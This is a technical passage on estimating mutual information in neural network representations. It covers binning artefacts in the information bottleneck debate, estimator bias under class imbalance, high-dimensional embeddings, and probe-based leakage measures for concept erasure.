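Much of the research on binned and quantized activations comes from a debate about a different quantity, the mutual information I(X;Z) between a network's input X and its representation Z. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) reports experiments on a small network trained to classify 12-bit inputs. Its hidden units used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and tracked I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) during training. Both rose at first, then I(X;Z) fell. They called the fall compression and proposed that it explains why trained networks do well on new data.

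Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replicated the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), then replaced tanh with ReLU units. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the team used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations seen during training. I(X;Z) no longer fell in the ReLU layers. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied publicly that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and gave an example of a ReLU network that did compress.

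Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight. As the weight grows, a tanh unit's outputs first spread over more bins and then pile up near −1 and 1, until almost all of them are in the two outermost bins. The binned information therefore rises and then falls to about 1 bit, whereas for a ReLU unit it keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues point out that the network doesn't use the bins in its operation, so the choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary.

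The true I(X;Z) couldn't settle the dispute. In a deterministic network, Z is a function of X, so I(X;Z) is the entropy of Z. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that, for continuous inputs and tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU units, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. For the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, I(X;Z) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits before and after training, whenever each input gets its own representation. In that case, a change in the plotted value comes from the binning.

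I(Z;Y) can't be infinite, because it never exceeds H(Y). *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it is also constant when activations are quantized to 12 bits, because different inputs still have different activations. It is constant for text embeddings that stay distinct after erasure for the same reason.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, criticized using one binning range for a whole ReLU network. The largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training, so all the values in a layer with small activations may fall in the lowest bin. They chose new bin edges for every layer and stage, with the same number of distinct activation values in each bin. With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't,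 depending only on their random starting weights.

### What the bins measured

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of this literature, concludes that the compression in information plane plots is often geometric. The binned I(X;Z) is small when the representations occupy few bins, either because they lie close together overall or because they form tight clusters. Geiger illustrates this with 512 points in four equally common classes, with one cluster per class. If the bins are wider than the gaps within a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters, the estimated mutual information with the label is the full 2 bits. Much wider bins bring this estimate close to zero, and very narrow bins would give 2 bits even if the classes were thoroughly mixed.

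In *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021) used a layer of only two units so that the geometry could be plotted. In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, the area covered by the representations shrank from about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7. With bins of a fixed width of 0.5, this shrinkage appeared as compression. Bins set to a tenth of each unit's range would not detect it, because they shrink with the data.

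Building noise into the network also makes I(X;Z) finite, and the noise is then part of the system, just as rounding is. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026, *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*) did this in about 500 networks and found that low I(X;Z) did not reliably go with tightly clustered classes. Strong noise can lower I(X;Z) even if the representations are widely spread. So if a developer adds noise before releasing embeddings, an analyst should measure the leakage of the noisy vectors directly rather than infer it from their geometry.

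### Exact values in quantized networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided analyst-chosen bins by using networks that round every activation to 8 bits before passing it on, both during and after training. A unit then takes at most 256 values, so a layer of d units has at most 256^d states. They used the same 12-bit task and computed the information from all 4,096 inputs. The last hidden layer and the output layer compressed in networks with tanh units, but only the output layer did in networks with ReLU units. Compression can therefore occur without analyst-chosen bins, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't universal.

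Lorenzen and colleagues also binned the activations of networks without rounding, using 30, 100 and 256 bins. Estimates of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both rose with the number of bins. With 30 bins and ReLU units, some layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the layers they were computed from, which is impossible for the true values. Networks rounded to 4 bits gave results similar to the binned ones but fitted the data worse. They infer that coarse bins discard information the network needs.

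*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) calls the 8-bit results unreliable. A layer with eight 8-bit units has 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, possible states, and by the paper's rule a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples. This objection doesn't apply to the 12-bit task, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs and so had no larger population to estimate. It does apply to their experiments on images of handwritten digits, which are a sample from a much larger population.

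### What saturation does to the label estimate

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of d such units has at most 2^d patterns, so its entropy is finite. But N samples can contain at most N different patterns, so the plug-in entropy can't exceed log₂ N. In a simulation with 1,000 samples of independent binary coordinates, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight coordinates and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits. They conclude that about 800 samples are enough for a layer of 7 binary units, and 10,000 for a layer of 10.

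For I(X;Z), saturation makes the estimate too low. For I(Z;Y), it makes the estimate too high, as in a joint histogram with too many cells. If each of the N samples has its own pattern, and N_y of them have label y, the plug-in entropy is log₂ N over all samples and log₂ N_y within class y. Subtracting the average within the classes leaves the entropy of the label frequencies:

Î(Z;Y) = log₂ N − Σ (N_y/N) · log₂ N_y = −Σ (N_y/N) · log₂(N_y/N)

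The label estimate becomes misleading well before the entropy levels off. The next table shows approximate averages for 1,000 samples of independent binary units, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, with two equally common classes and no leak.

| Units | True entropy of Z (bits) | Average plug-in entropy (bits) | Average leakage estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.9 | 0.10 |
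| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

At seven units, the entropy is wrong by only about 1 percent, but the estimate shows a leak of 0.1 bits where there is none. The sample sizes that Nothnagel and Geiger recommend are therefore too small for measuring leakage. If all patterns are equally common, 7 units and 800 samples give a false leak of about 0.11 bits, and 10 units and 10,000 samples give about 0.07 bits. Keeping the false leak below 0.01 bits would allow at most 3 units with 800 samples and 7 units with 10,000.

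Trained networks can use far fewer activation patterns than are available to them. In one network that Nothnagel and Geiger trained on handwritten digits, the entropy of a ten-unit layer ended just above log₂ 10, which suggests that nearly all images produced one of ten patterns, one for each digit. Many samples in such a layer share exactly the same activation vector, so 10,000 samples are more than enough to count how often each pattern occurs.

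### Which criticisms apply to concept labels

Estimated mutual information depends on bin width for concept labels as well as for inputs. In the running example, bins of width 1 with edges at whole numbers give the full 0.311 bits. Suppose an "eraser" divides every activation by 8. All values now lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so the same bins separate them only by sign and the estimate is zero. The leakage hasn't changed, because multiplying by 8 recovers the original values. If the system stored the shrunken values in such coarse steps and kept no other copy, the information would be lost.

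The same example shows how a later layer can seem to gain information about the label. If the next layer multiplies the shrunken values by 8, the binned estimate jumps from zero to 0.311 bits. Geiger explains that the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to binned values, because those of one layer don't determine those of the next. An analyst who uses fixed bins to compare a representation before and after erasure can also mistake a change in scale for a change in information. Using one range for all 768 coordinates of an embedding is also risky, because a coordinate whose values all land in one bin gets an estimate of zero, however much information it carries about the label.

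Binning can also hide a leak when units saturate. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the top bin covers every tanh output above 0.933. If a unit's input is always 2 in class 0 and 4 in class 1, its outputs are 0.964 and 0.9993. Both fall in the top bin, so the estimated mutual information is zero even though the unit's output determines the class. In bfloat16 the two outputs stay distinct. If the inputs were 4 and 5, bfloat16 would round both outputs to 1, and a system that kept only the rounded outputs would not leak the class through this unit.

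Kernel density estimates can miss label information too. Geiger cites a 2018 study by Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi of a network that classified handwritten digits with 96.93 percent accuracy. They used a kernel estimate and found about 1 bit of label information in the network's last layer. With ten equally common classes, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits, so the estimate must be far too low. Geiger suggests that they may have used too wide a bandwidth or too few samples. He also warns against comparing results from different estimators. The same warning applies to comparing leakage estimated with bins before erasure to leakage estimated with nearest neighbours afterwards.

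Lorenzen and colleagues found that information about the label can rise even if a network learns nothing about the label. When they trained their 8-bit networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs, accuracy on the true labels didn't improve. But I(Z;Y), computed with the true labels, rose in the hidden layers, most clearly with ReLU units, because the networks had learned to give more inputs their own representation. A high leakage figure can likewise come from a representation that merely differs from text to text, even if nothing in it would help a classifier predict gender for a new text.

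The dispute began over whether networks compress their inputs during training, but compression has little bearing on leakage. A layer that retains only 1 bit of information about its input can still leak gender completely if that bit encodes gender.

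## How does class imbalance change the estimate?

The two classes in the running example are equally common. Real concept labels are often less balanced. For example, a religion or the minority gender in a profession may account for 1 percent of the texts. Imbalance changes the true leakage, because the class frequencies are part of its definition. It also changes the estimation error, because the analyst has few samples of the rare class.

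### The true leakage

For two classes, the mutual information can be at most H(Y), which is 1 bit when the classes are equally common, 0.469 bits when one makes up 10 percent of the examples, and 0.081 bits when it makes up 1 percent.

Below the ceiling, the leakage also depends on which class is rare. In the running example, the narrow class is uniform on [−1, 1] and the wide class on [−2, 2]. Let w be the share of inputs in the wide class. Half of that class lies beyond ±1, where the label is certain. The inner region holds the remaining 1 − w/2 of the inputs, and the wide class makes up (w/2)/(1 − w/2) of them. So

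I(Z;Y) = h(w) − (1 − w/2) · h( (w/2) / (1 − w/2) )

For a wide class of 10 percent, the leakage is 0.469 − 0.95 · h(0.053) ≈ 0.186 bits. For a narrow class of the same size, w is 0.9 and the leakage is 0.469 − 0.55 · h(0.818) ≈ 0.093 bits.

| Share of the rarer class | H(Y) | Leakage if the wide class is rare | Divided by H(Y) | Leakage if the narrow class is rare | Divided by H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
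| 50% | 1 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.186 | 0.397 | 0.093 | 0.198 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.035 | 0.438 | 0.010 | 0.123 |

Mutual information is higher when the rare class is the wide one, because half of that class's members have values that never occur in the narrow class. No value identifies a member of the narrow class with certainty. If the narrow class makes up 10 percent of the data, a value between −1 and 1 raises its probability to only 18 percent.

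Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are severely exposed. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) treats a patient's disease as the label and a test result as the observation. It distinguishes the average information a test provides from the information in one particular result, which is the divergence between the disease probabilities before and after that result. In the running example with a wide class of 1 percent, a value beyond ±1 provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit if the classes were equal. Such values occur in 0.5 percent of inputs but account for 0.033 of the 0.035 bits of mutual information.

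### Dividing by the label entropy

Dividing the leakage by H(Y) gives a normalized mutual information between 0 and 1. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) uses this ratio to evaluate classifiers on imbalanced data. One advantage is that a classifier that always guesses the majority class scores zero, even if its accuracy is 99 percent.

But the ratio still depends on class frequencies. In the table, it rises from 0.311 to 0.438 as the wide class becomes rarer, and falls from 0.311 to 0.123 as the narrow class becomes rarer. As the rare class's frequency approaches zero, the ratio approaches the fraction of that class that lies where the common class never occurs. This fraction is one half for the wide class and zero for the narrow class.

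Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, argue for this ratio in a different comparison, where they score several candidate groupings of the same objects against one true grouping. The usual practice is to divide by the average entropy of the two groupings, which makes the score depend on the candidate's own entropy. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true grouping alone.

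Their objection applies to binned activations. With equal classes in the running example, four and eight equal-width bins both keep all 0.311 bits. Dividing by the average of the bin entropy and the label entropy H(Y) gives 0.22 for four bins and 0.16 for eight, although the leakage is the same. Dividing by H(Y) alone avoids this problem, but within one data set it only multiplies every result by the same constant, and it doesn't make data sets with different class frequencies comparable.

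When one class has few examples, the estimate of H(Y) is also uncertain. In random samples of 1,000 from a population with a 1 percent class, the number of rare examples has a standard deviation of about 3. The estimated entropy is 0.060 bits with 7 rare examples and 0.100 bits with 13.

For weak leaks, a different factor works better. Suppose the two class distributions differ only slightly everywhere, and the rare class has frequency p. The overall distribution is then close to that of the common class. The rare class differs from it by 1 − p times the gap between the classes, and the common class by p times the gap. For small differences, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is proportional to the squared difference, so the leakage is proportional to

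p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Compared with equal classes, the leakage shrinks by a factor of 4p(1 − p), which is 0.36 when p is 10 percent and 0.04 when p is 1 percent. A weak leak of 0.05 bits with equal classes becomes 0.018 bits at 10 percent and 0.002 bits at 1 percent. Dividing by H(Y) only partly corrects for this, since the normalized value at 1 percent is still about half its value with equal classes.

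An analyst could divide by 4p(1 − p) instead, but only if no region belongs mainly to one class. For the wide class at 1 percent, this gives 0.89 bits instead of 0.311.

### Binning with a rare class

The leading-order bias of a binned estimate depends on the numbers of bins, classes and samples, but not on the class frequencies. For 30 bins, two classes and 1,000 samples, it is 0.021 bits. Imbalance lowers the label entropy, which is the maximum possible mutual information, so the same bias becomes a larger share of that maximum. It is 2 percent when the classes are equal, 4 percent when the rarer class makes up 10 percent of the samples, and 26 percent when it makes up 1 percent.

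The formula isn't reliable in the last case, because 10 rare samples spread over 30 bins average one third of a sample per bin. With equal-count bins and no leak, the number of rare samples in a bin follows a hypergeometric distribution, which gives an exact average estimate of 0.019 bits, or 23 percent of the ceiling. The formula's result is only slightly higher. The weak leak described above would be 0.002 bits at this frequency, a tenth of the bias.

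With 256 bins, the formula predicts a bias of 0.184 bits, more than twice the ceiling of 0.081. The actual average is about 0.049 bits, because a typical bin with a rare sample also holds about three common ones. Subtracting the predicted bias would give −0.135 bits, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative.

### Nearest neighbours with a rare class

Ross's estimator averages zero when the representation carries no information about the label, however rare a class is, because the argument for that result applies to each class separately. When the representation does carry information, a rare class causes a problem because the ball around a sample must cover a large share of the class to reach the k-th neighbour with the same label. That share averages k/N_y, where N_y is the number of samples in the class. With k = 3, it is 30 percent for a class of 10 samples and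 0.6 percent for a class of 500.

Such a large ball mixes regions where only the rare class occurs with regions where both classes do. For example, suppose there are 10 samples from the wide class and 990 from the narrow one, and one of the rare samples is at 1.5, where only the wide class occurs. A ball around it that covers 30 percent of the wide class extends inwards to 0.8, and about 99 common samples lie between 0.8 and 1. The estimator therefore counts 3 rare samples among roughly 100 neighbours, whereas an accurate local estimate would count only rare ones.

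Averaged over the positions of the samples, the estimate is about 0.014 bits, while the true leakage is 0.035 bits. If the narrow class is the rare one, the average estimate is about 0.008 bits and the true leakage is 0.010 bits. The error is smaller in the second case because the true density ratio is the same throughout the narrow class, so only balls that extend beyond ±1 distort the estimate of that ratio.

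A smaller k makes the ball smaller but the estimate noisier. With no leak, the value for a single rare sample has a standard deviation of about 0.8 bits at k = 3 and 1.8 bits at k = 1. The average of the 10 values at k = 3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 bits if they were independent, but they share neighbours, so this is only a rough guide. This noise looks harmless in the overall estimate because the rare class has a weight of only 1 percent.

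When scikit-learn lowers k for a class with too few members, the ball reaches the most distant member. On average, it covers two thirds of a class of three and half of a class of two, so the estimate can retain almost no detail about such a class.

A test in Debian's *test_mutual_info.py* adds one sample, far from all the others, with a new label and checks that the estimate doesn't change. Leaving out such a label is sensible because one sample isn't enough to estimate how a class is distributed. But if many values of a religion label occur only once, the estimate describes only the remaining religions, and the analyst should compute H(Y) over the same religions.

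An estimator that fixes the total number of neighbours instead still suffers from the shortage of rare samples. Witter and Houghton (2021), in *A note on the unbiased estimation of mutual information*, take the h samples closest to each point, including the point itself, and count how many have the same label as the point. Their basic formula compares that fraction with 1/C, where C is the number of labels, which assumes that the labels are equally common. When the true mutual information is zero and h is large, the formula gives log₂ C − H(Y), which is 0.53 bits for two classes with a 90 to 10 split.

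They calculate the estimate's exact average under independence from the class counts and subtract it, so the corrected estimate averages zero when the representation and label are independent. However, h must be about 300 for a ball to contain three other members of a 1 percent class, and the ball is then as large as Ross's. They also suggest choosing the h that gives the highest corrected estimate. If the representation and label are independent, this picks the largest of several values scattered around zero, so the result is too high on average.

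Kernel estimates have the same limitation. Moon and colleagues compute one term per class, with a bandwidth set by that class's sample size, and weight it by the class frequency. Their proof that the error falls in proportion to 1/N treats the class frequencies as constants, so it gives little reason to expect a small error when a class has only 10 members.

### Subsampling and oversampling

To compare representations from data sets with different class frequencies, an analyst can estimate the leakage as if all classes were equally common. This balanced leakage is the unweighted Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class distributions. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as symmetric and bounded. The leakage at unequal frequencies isn't symmetric. In the running example, with one class at 10 percent, swapping the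 two class distributions changes it from 0.186 to 0.093 bits.

Ross suggests drawing equal numbers of samples from each distribution. For an existing data set, that means keeping all the rare samples and a random selection of the common ones. His estimator then needs no changes.

Whether subsampling the common class to match the rare one works depends on the number of rare samples. If 1 percent of 98,000 biographies belong to the rare class, the analyst has 980 from each class, and in the running example the average error at k = 3 is only about 0.001 bits. With 10 from each class, the average estimate is about 0.17 bits instead of 0.311. Repeating the subsampling and averaging the results reduces noise from the common class, but every repetition uses the same 10 rare samples.

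Copying rare samples until the classes are equal is much worse, because the copies distort the estimate in the same way duplicated texts do. Suppose the analyst copies each of 10 rare samples until there are 990 in total, and the software breaks ties with tiny noise. At k = 3, the estimate averages about 0.92 bits even if the representation contains no information about the label.

### Reweighting

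Reweighting keeps all the samples but gives each class the same total weight. For bins, the analyst computes a histogram for each class, averages the histograms with equal weights to get the overall distribution, and calculates the divergence of each class from that average. With B bins, two classes and no leak, the leading-order bias is

(B − 1)/8 · (1/N₀ + 1/N₁) nats

where N₀ and N₁ are the class sizes. The smaller class dominates the bias. With 30 bins, 980 rare and 97,020 common samples, it is 0.005 bits, about half the bias after subsampling, because reweighting uses the whole common class. With 10 rare and 990 common samples, the approximation fails again, and a direct calculation gives an average of about 0.51 bits. The same data gave 0.019 bits at the original frequencies, so making the classes equal has turned a bias of a quarter of the ceiling into one of half the ceiling.

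Reweighting a neighbour estimate is less straightforward. Ross describes it as weighting each term in the averages so that all the class distributions count equally, but doesn't mention the overall density. An analyst who follows this literally might weight each point's value but still count neighbours in the original sample, where one class is rare. The result is then wrong even with unlimited data.

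In the running example, when the wide class makes up 10 percent of the data, the narrow class diverges from the overall distribution by 0.074 bits and the wide class by 1.198 bits. The unweighted average is 0.636 bits, about twice the balanced leakage of 0.311 bits. If the narrow class makes up 10 percent instead, the average is 0.435 bits. If the wide class makes up 1 percent, the average is 1.416 bits, which is impossible for mutual information with a two-class label because it can't exceed 1 bit.

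The formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence in dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page of documentation for a Python package, shows what is missing. It uses the same weights to mix the distributions and to average their entropies. If P is the original mixture and M the mixture with equal weights, changing only the average gives

(1/C) Σ D(P_y ‖ P) = (1/C) Σ D(P_y ‖ M) + D(M ‖ P)

The last term is never negative, so the shortcut overstates the balanced leakage unless P and M are the same. They are the same when there is no leak, so a test on perfectly erased data would not reveal the mistake. The mistake can also be hard to see in a small sample. With 10 samples from the wide class, 990 from the narrow one and k = 3, the shortcut gives about 0.37 bits on average. This is close to 0.311 only because the large neighbourhoods offset most of the excess, and more data would move the estimate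 towards 1.416.

In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) propose an estimator for mutual information under a uniform label distribution. It gives each sample a weight inversely proportional to the size of its class, and uses these weights both to average over samples and to count the neighbours inside a ball.

They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if k grows with the sample size within two limits. For a discrete label and a one-dimensional representation, no k satisfies both limits until the sample has about a million points. In practice, they recommend k = 4 or 5. Their experiments used two continuous variables, so the results provide no direct evidence about concept labels.

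Small values of k are risky here when one class is rare. With 10 rare and 990 common samples, a rare sample gets about 100 times the weight of a common one. The ball around a common sample usually contains no rare samples, so its weighted count is far below average, which raises the estimate. At k = 5, the printed formula averages roughly 0.5 bits when there is no leak. Subsampling with Ross's estimator discards more data but doesn't have this bias.

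### Reporting the classes separately

An analyst can also report each class's divergence from the overall distribution along with its frequency. When the rare class is wide and has a frequency of 10 percent, the divergence is 0.074 bits for the common class and 1.198 bits for the rare one. The leak therefore mainly exposes the rare class, which an analyst couldn't tell from the total of 0.186 bits alone. These values don't apply to a population with other class frequencies, because the overall distribution would change.

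Class rates, the shares of each class that a classifier labels correctly, can be carried over to data with different class frequencies as long as the distribution within each class stays the same. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that because these rates don't depend on class frequencies, they give only partial information. With two classes, the rates and the frequencies together determine the proportions in the full table of true and predicted labels.

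In the running example, the rule "wide class if |Z| exceeds 1" is right for 50 percent of the wide class and 100 percent of the narrow class. These two numbers are enough to calculate the leakage at any class frequencies, because the rule keeps all the information Z has about the label. For a real embedding, the same calculation gives only the information in the probe's predictions, which is a lower bound on the leakage.

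### Which class frequencies to use

Gao and colleagues distinguish factual from potential influence. Their example is an imaginary city with very few smokers, where smoking always leads to lung cancer. The factual influence of smoking on cancer in that city is small, but its potential influence is large.

A developer who wants to know how much released embeddings reveal about users needs the mutual information under the class frequencies of the people whose texts the system will process. If the test set has a different class mix, the analyst should reweight it to match that population. Weighting the classes equally would instead estimate the mutual information for a population with equal class frequencies, not for the system's users.

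Balanced leakage is better for comparing erasure methods across data sets because differences in class frequencies no longer affect it, though the data sets may still differ in other ways, such as text length. On a single data set, comparisons at the original frequencies are valid, but the ranking can depend on those frequencies. Suppose one eraser leaves women with the wide distribution and men with the narrow one, and another does the reverse. Both have a balanced leakage of 0.311 bits, but in a profession where 10 percent of the people are women, the first leaks 0.186 bits and the second 0.093.

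Equal weights become arbitrary when a label has many values, because they depend on how someone drew up the categories. If an analyst splits the wide class of the running example into two categories that the representation can't tell apart, the balanced leakage falls from 0.311 to 0.252 bits. Splitting the narrow class this way instead raises it to 0.317 bits. For religion, the balanced leakage could differ between two data sets because only one lists Catholics and Protestants separately.

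Gao and colleagues prefer the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any class frequencies can produce. Benish describes the same maximum for diagnostic tests. In the running example, the capacity is 0.322 bits, reached when 40 percent of inputs belong to the wide class. Splitting a category into identical parts doesn't change it. Capacity suits a developer who doesn't know who will use the embeddings and wants a worst-case figure. Estimating it requires searching over class frequencies, and with noisy estimates the search tends to favour frequencies at which chance errors make the leak look larger.

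## Should one measure single coordinates, a projection or the whole vector?

Binning and nearest-neighbour estimators can both work well on a single number, but a BERT vector has 768 coordinates. An analyst can score each coordinate separately, apply an estimator to whole vectors, or first reduce each vector to one number. These choices can give very different results for the same representation.

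### Coordinates that leak only together

Suppose two coordinates, Z₁ and Z₂, are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and the label is 0 if they have the same sign and 1 if their signs differ. This is a continuous version of the exclusive-or function. Z₁ is uniform on [−1, 1] in both classes, so its mutual information with the label is zero, and the same is true of Z₂. Together, the two coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information between the whole vector and the label is 1 bit.

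Checking pairs of coordinates would catch this leak but not all similar ones. If the label depends on whether the number of negative values among three coordinates is even, each pair of those coordinates is also independent of the label. An embedding with 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, and checking them all can still miss a leak that involves a larger group.

Physicists face the same problem when they choose measurements to distinguish two kinds of particle collision. Carrara and Ernst (2017), in *On the Upper Limit of Separability*, warn that variables may be useful together even if each one differs little between the classes.

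### Coordinates that repeat each other

Redundant coordinates, by contrast, make the sum of the scores larger than the information in the whole vector. If a vector consists of ten identical copies of the coordinate in the running example, which carries 0.311 bits about the label, the scores add up to 3.11 bits. The whole vector still carries only 0.311 bits, and the label has only 1 bit of entropy.

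Carrara and Ernst found that measurements of simulated collisions carried overlapping information. Eight basic measurements carried an estimated 0.36 bits about the type of collision, and so did ten quantities calculated from those eight. All 18 together carried an estimated 0.37 bits, about half the sum of the two separate estimates.

### What a maximum, a mean and a sum can mean

Each coordinate is a function of Z, so its true score can't exceed the leakage. The highest score and the mean score are therefore both lower bounds on the leakage, but the mean is usually much weaker because uninformative coordinates dilute it. If one coordinate determines gender and the other 767 are noise, the mean is 0.0013 bits. The mean measures how much a randomly chosen coordinate reveals on average, which is rarely what a developer wants to know.

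The sum can be higher or lower than the leakage. It is at most the leakage if the coordinates are independent of each other, as in the exclusive-or example, and at least the leakage if they are independent within each class. Embedding coordinates are usually correlated both overall and within each class, so neither rule applies.

These bounds hold for the true scores. The maximum of the estimated scores is biased upward, because the coordinate with the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error. If there is no leak and the 768 estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 bits, the largest estimate will average about 0.03 bits. To avoid this bias, the analyst can choose the coordinate on one part of the data and estimate its score on another.

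For a label with many values, the analyst can also score a coordinate against one class at a time. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) defines a unit's labeled mutual information as the largest value of I(unit; "is the input in class y?") over all classes y. This score can identify a unit that responds to a single religion. But with ten equally common religions, it can't exceed the binary entropy h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so it isn't comparable between labels with different numbers of classes.

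### Why whole vectors are hard to compare

An estimator that uses all the coordinates at once could in principle detect the exclusive-or leak and count redundant information only once. But with so many coordinates, a joint histogram saturates, and even a point's nearest neighbours are far from it.

Suppose the coordinates are independent and uniform, and a class has 500 samples. A cube containing three of them holds about 0.6 percent of the class. Each side of the cube must span 0.6 percent of the coordinate's range with one coordinate, 8 percent with two, 60 percent with ten, and more than 99 percent with 768. With 768 coordinates, the estimator therefore averages over almost the full range of every coordinate, including regions where the class proportions differ.

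Euclidean distances have the same problem. In a sample of 1,000 vectors with 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates, a vector's nearest neighbour is only about 7 percent closer to it than the average vector is. The one coordinate that leaks information about the label can therefore differ almost as much between nearest neighbours as between random vectors.

Even one irrelevant coordinate can increase the estimation error. In the running example with 1,000 samples and k = 3, Ross's estimate is about 0.002 bits too low. Adding an unrelated coordinate that is uniform on [−2, 2] leaves the true leakage at 0.311 bits but increases the error to about 0.02 bits. Adding two such coordinates increases it to about 0.05 bits.

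Carrara and Ernst (2023), in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions*, report that the KSG estimator usually handles a few redundant coordinates well, but that independent noise coordinates make its estimates too low. They cite a benchmark of 40 data sets in which KSG was accurate on 17 and too low on the other 23. They also cite a result that its bias is of order N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the total number of coordinates in both variables. At that rate, halving the bias takes about 1,000 times as much data when d is 10.

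Gao and colleagues met the same difficulty in tests with only two or three coordinates per variable. Fixed bins failed with two coordinates each (four joint dimensions), and with three each (six joint dimensions) their own estimator was not the most accurate. Six dimensions are less than 1 percent of a BERT vector, and the variables in this test were strongly dependent, unlike a well-erased representation and its label.

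Since noise coordinates lower the KSG estimate, Carrara and Ernst search for the subset of coordinates with the highest estimate. They adapt a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. They found the search accurate at every number of dimensions they could test, but it could take nearly a day with about 200 dimensions. After erasure, this approach has the same weakness as taking the maximum over coordinates. If there is no leak, the search returns the largest of many chance errors, so the analyst would have to re-estimate the chosen subset on new data.

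A whole-vector estimate near zero may therefore mean either that the eraser worked or that the neighbours were too far away to reveal a leak.

### Using a probe's score as the projection

The alternative is to reduce the vector to one number before estimating anything. For any function f, the data-processing inequality gives

I(f(Z);Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

so a poor choice of f can only hide information. With two classes, nothing is lost if f(z) is the true probability of class 1 given z. Carrara and Ernst explain why in terms of bins: an ideal classifier merges the regions of the input space that have the same class proportions, and the remaining uncertainty about the label depends only on those proportions. In the running example, the true probability of class 1 is 1/3 between −1 and 1 and 1 beyond. A score with just these two values keeps all 0.311 bits. In the exclusive-or example, the true probability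 is always 0 or 1, and the score keeps the full bit.

A probe is an attempt to learn this function, which leads to a simple procedure:

1. Split the data into two parts, with all copies of a text in the same part.
2. Train the probe on one part, including any choice of settings.
3. Compute its score for every vector in the other part.
4. Estimate the information between these scores and the labels with a one-dimensional method, such as Ross's estimator.

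The split matters because a probe can memorise labels. With up to 769 biographies, a linear probe on 768 coordinates can usually fit any labels perfectly, so its scores on the same biographies would show a leak of up to 1 bit even after perfect erasure. On new data, the probe is a fixed function, so if Z is independent of Y, the score is too, and Ross's estimator averages zero.

The probe's log-odds are a better choice than its probabilities. Both carry the same information, but in 32-bit floating point any log-odds above about 17 become a probability of exactly 1, which creates ties. With more than two classes, the ideal score consists of several probabilities, so a label with many values brings back some of the difficulty of estimating mutual information in high dimensions.

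Carrara and Ernst (2017) compared probe scores with whole-vector estimates. They generated two normally distributed classes in five dimensions, at 25 levels of separation, and trained a small neural network on each data set. At every level, the information in the network's output on test data agreed closely with the five-dimensional KSG estimate. When the network had too few units or too little training, its output contained less information.

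The choice of probe mattered in their simulated Higgs boson data. KSG gave 0.22 bits for seven variables together. The output of their own network carried 0.19 bits, while the outputs of another group's shallow and deep networks carried 0.15 and 0.22 bits. An analyst who had tried only the shallow network would have missed about a third of the information. These data had few dimensions and clear differences between the classes, so they are weak evidence that a probe would find a faint leak in 768 coordinates.

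### Using the probe's cross-entropy instead

A probe that outputs probabilities also allows a shortcut. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) on held-out data, where q(y|z) is the probability it gave to the correct label. The estimate is

Î = H(Y) − cross-entropy

This needs no bins or neighbours and works for any number of classes. But it measures both how well the score separates the classes and whether the stated probabilities are right. If S is the probe's score, then with unlimited data

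H(Y) − cross-entropy = I(S;Y) − calibration error

The calibration error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities at each score and the probe's predicted probabilities. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy figure can't exceed the information in the score.

Suppose a probe for the running example correctly distinguishes the inner region from the outer one and assigns class 1 a probability of 99 percent in the outer region. The correct probability of class 1 in the inner region is 1/3. The table shows what happens if the probe is overconfident there.

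| Reported probability of class 1 in the inner region | H(Y) − cross-entropy (bits) | Information in the score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.308 | 0.311 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.311 |
| 0.05 | −0.121 | 0.311 |

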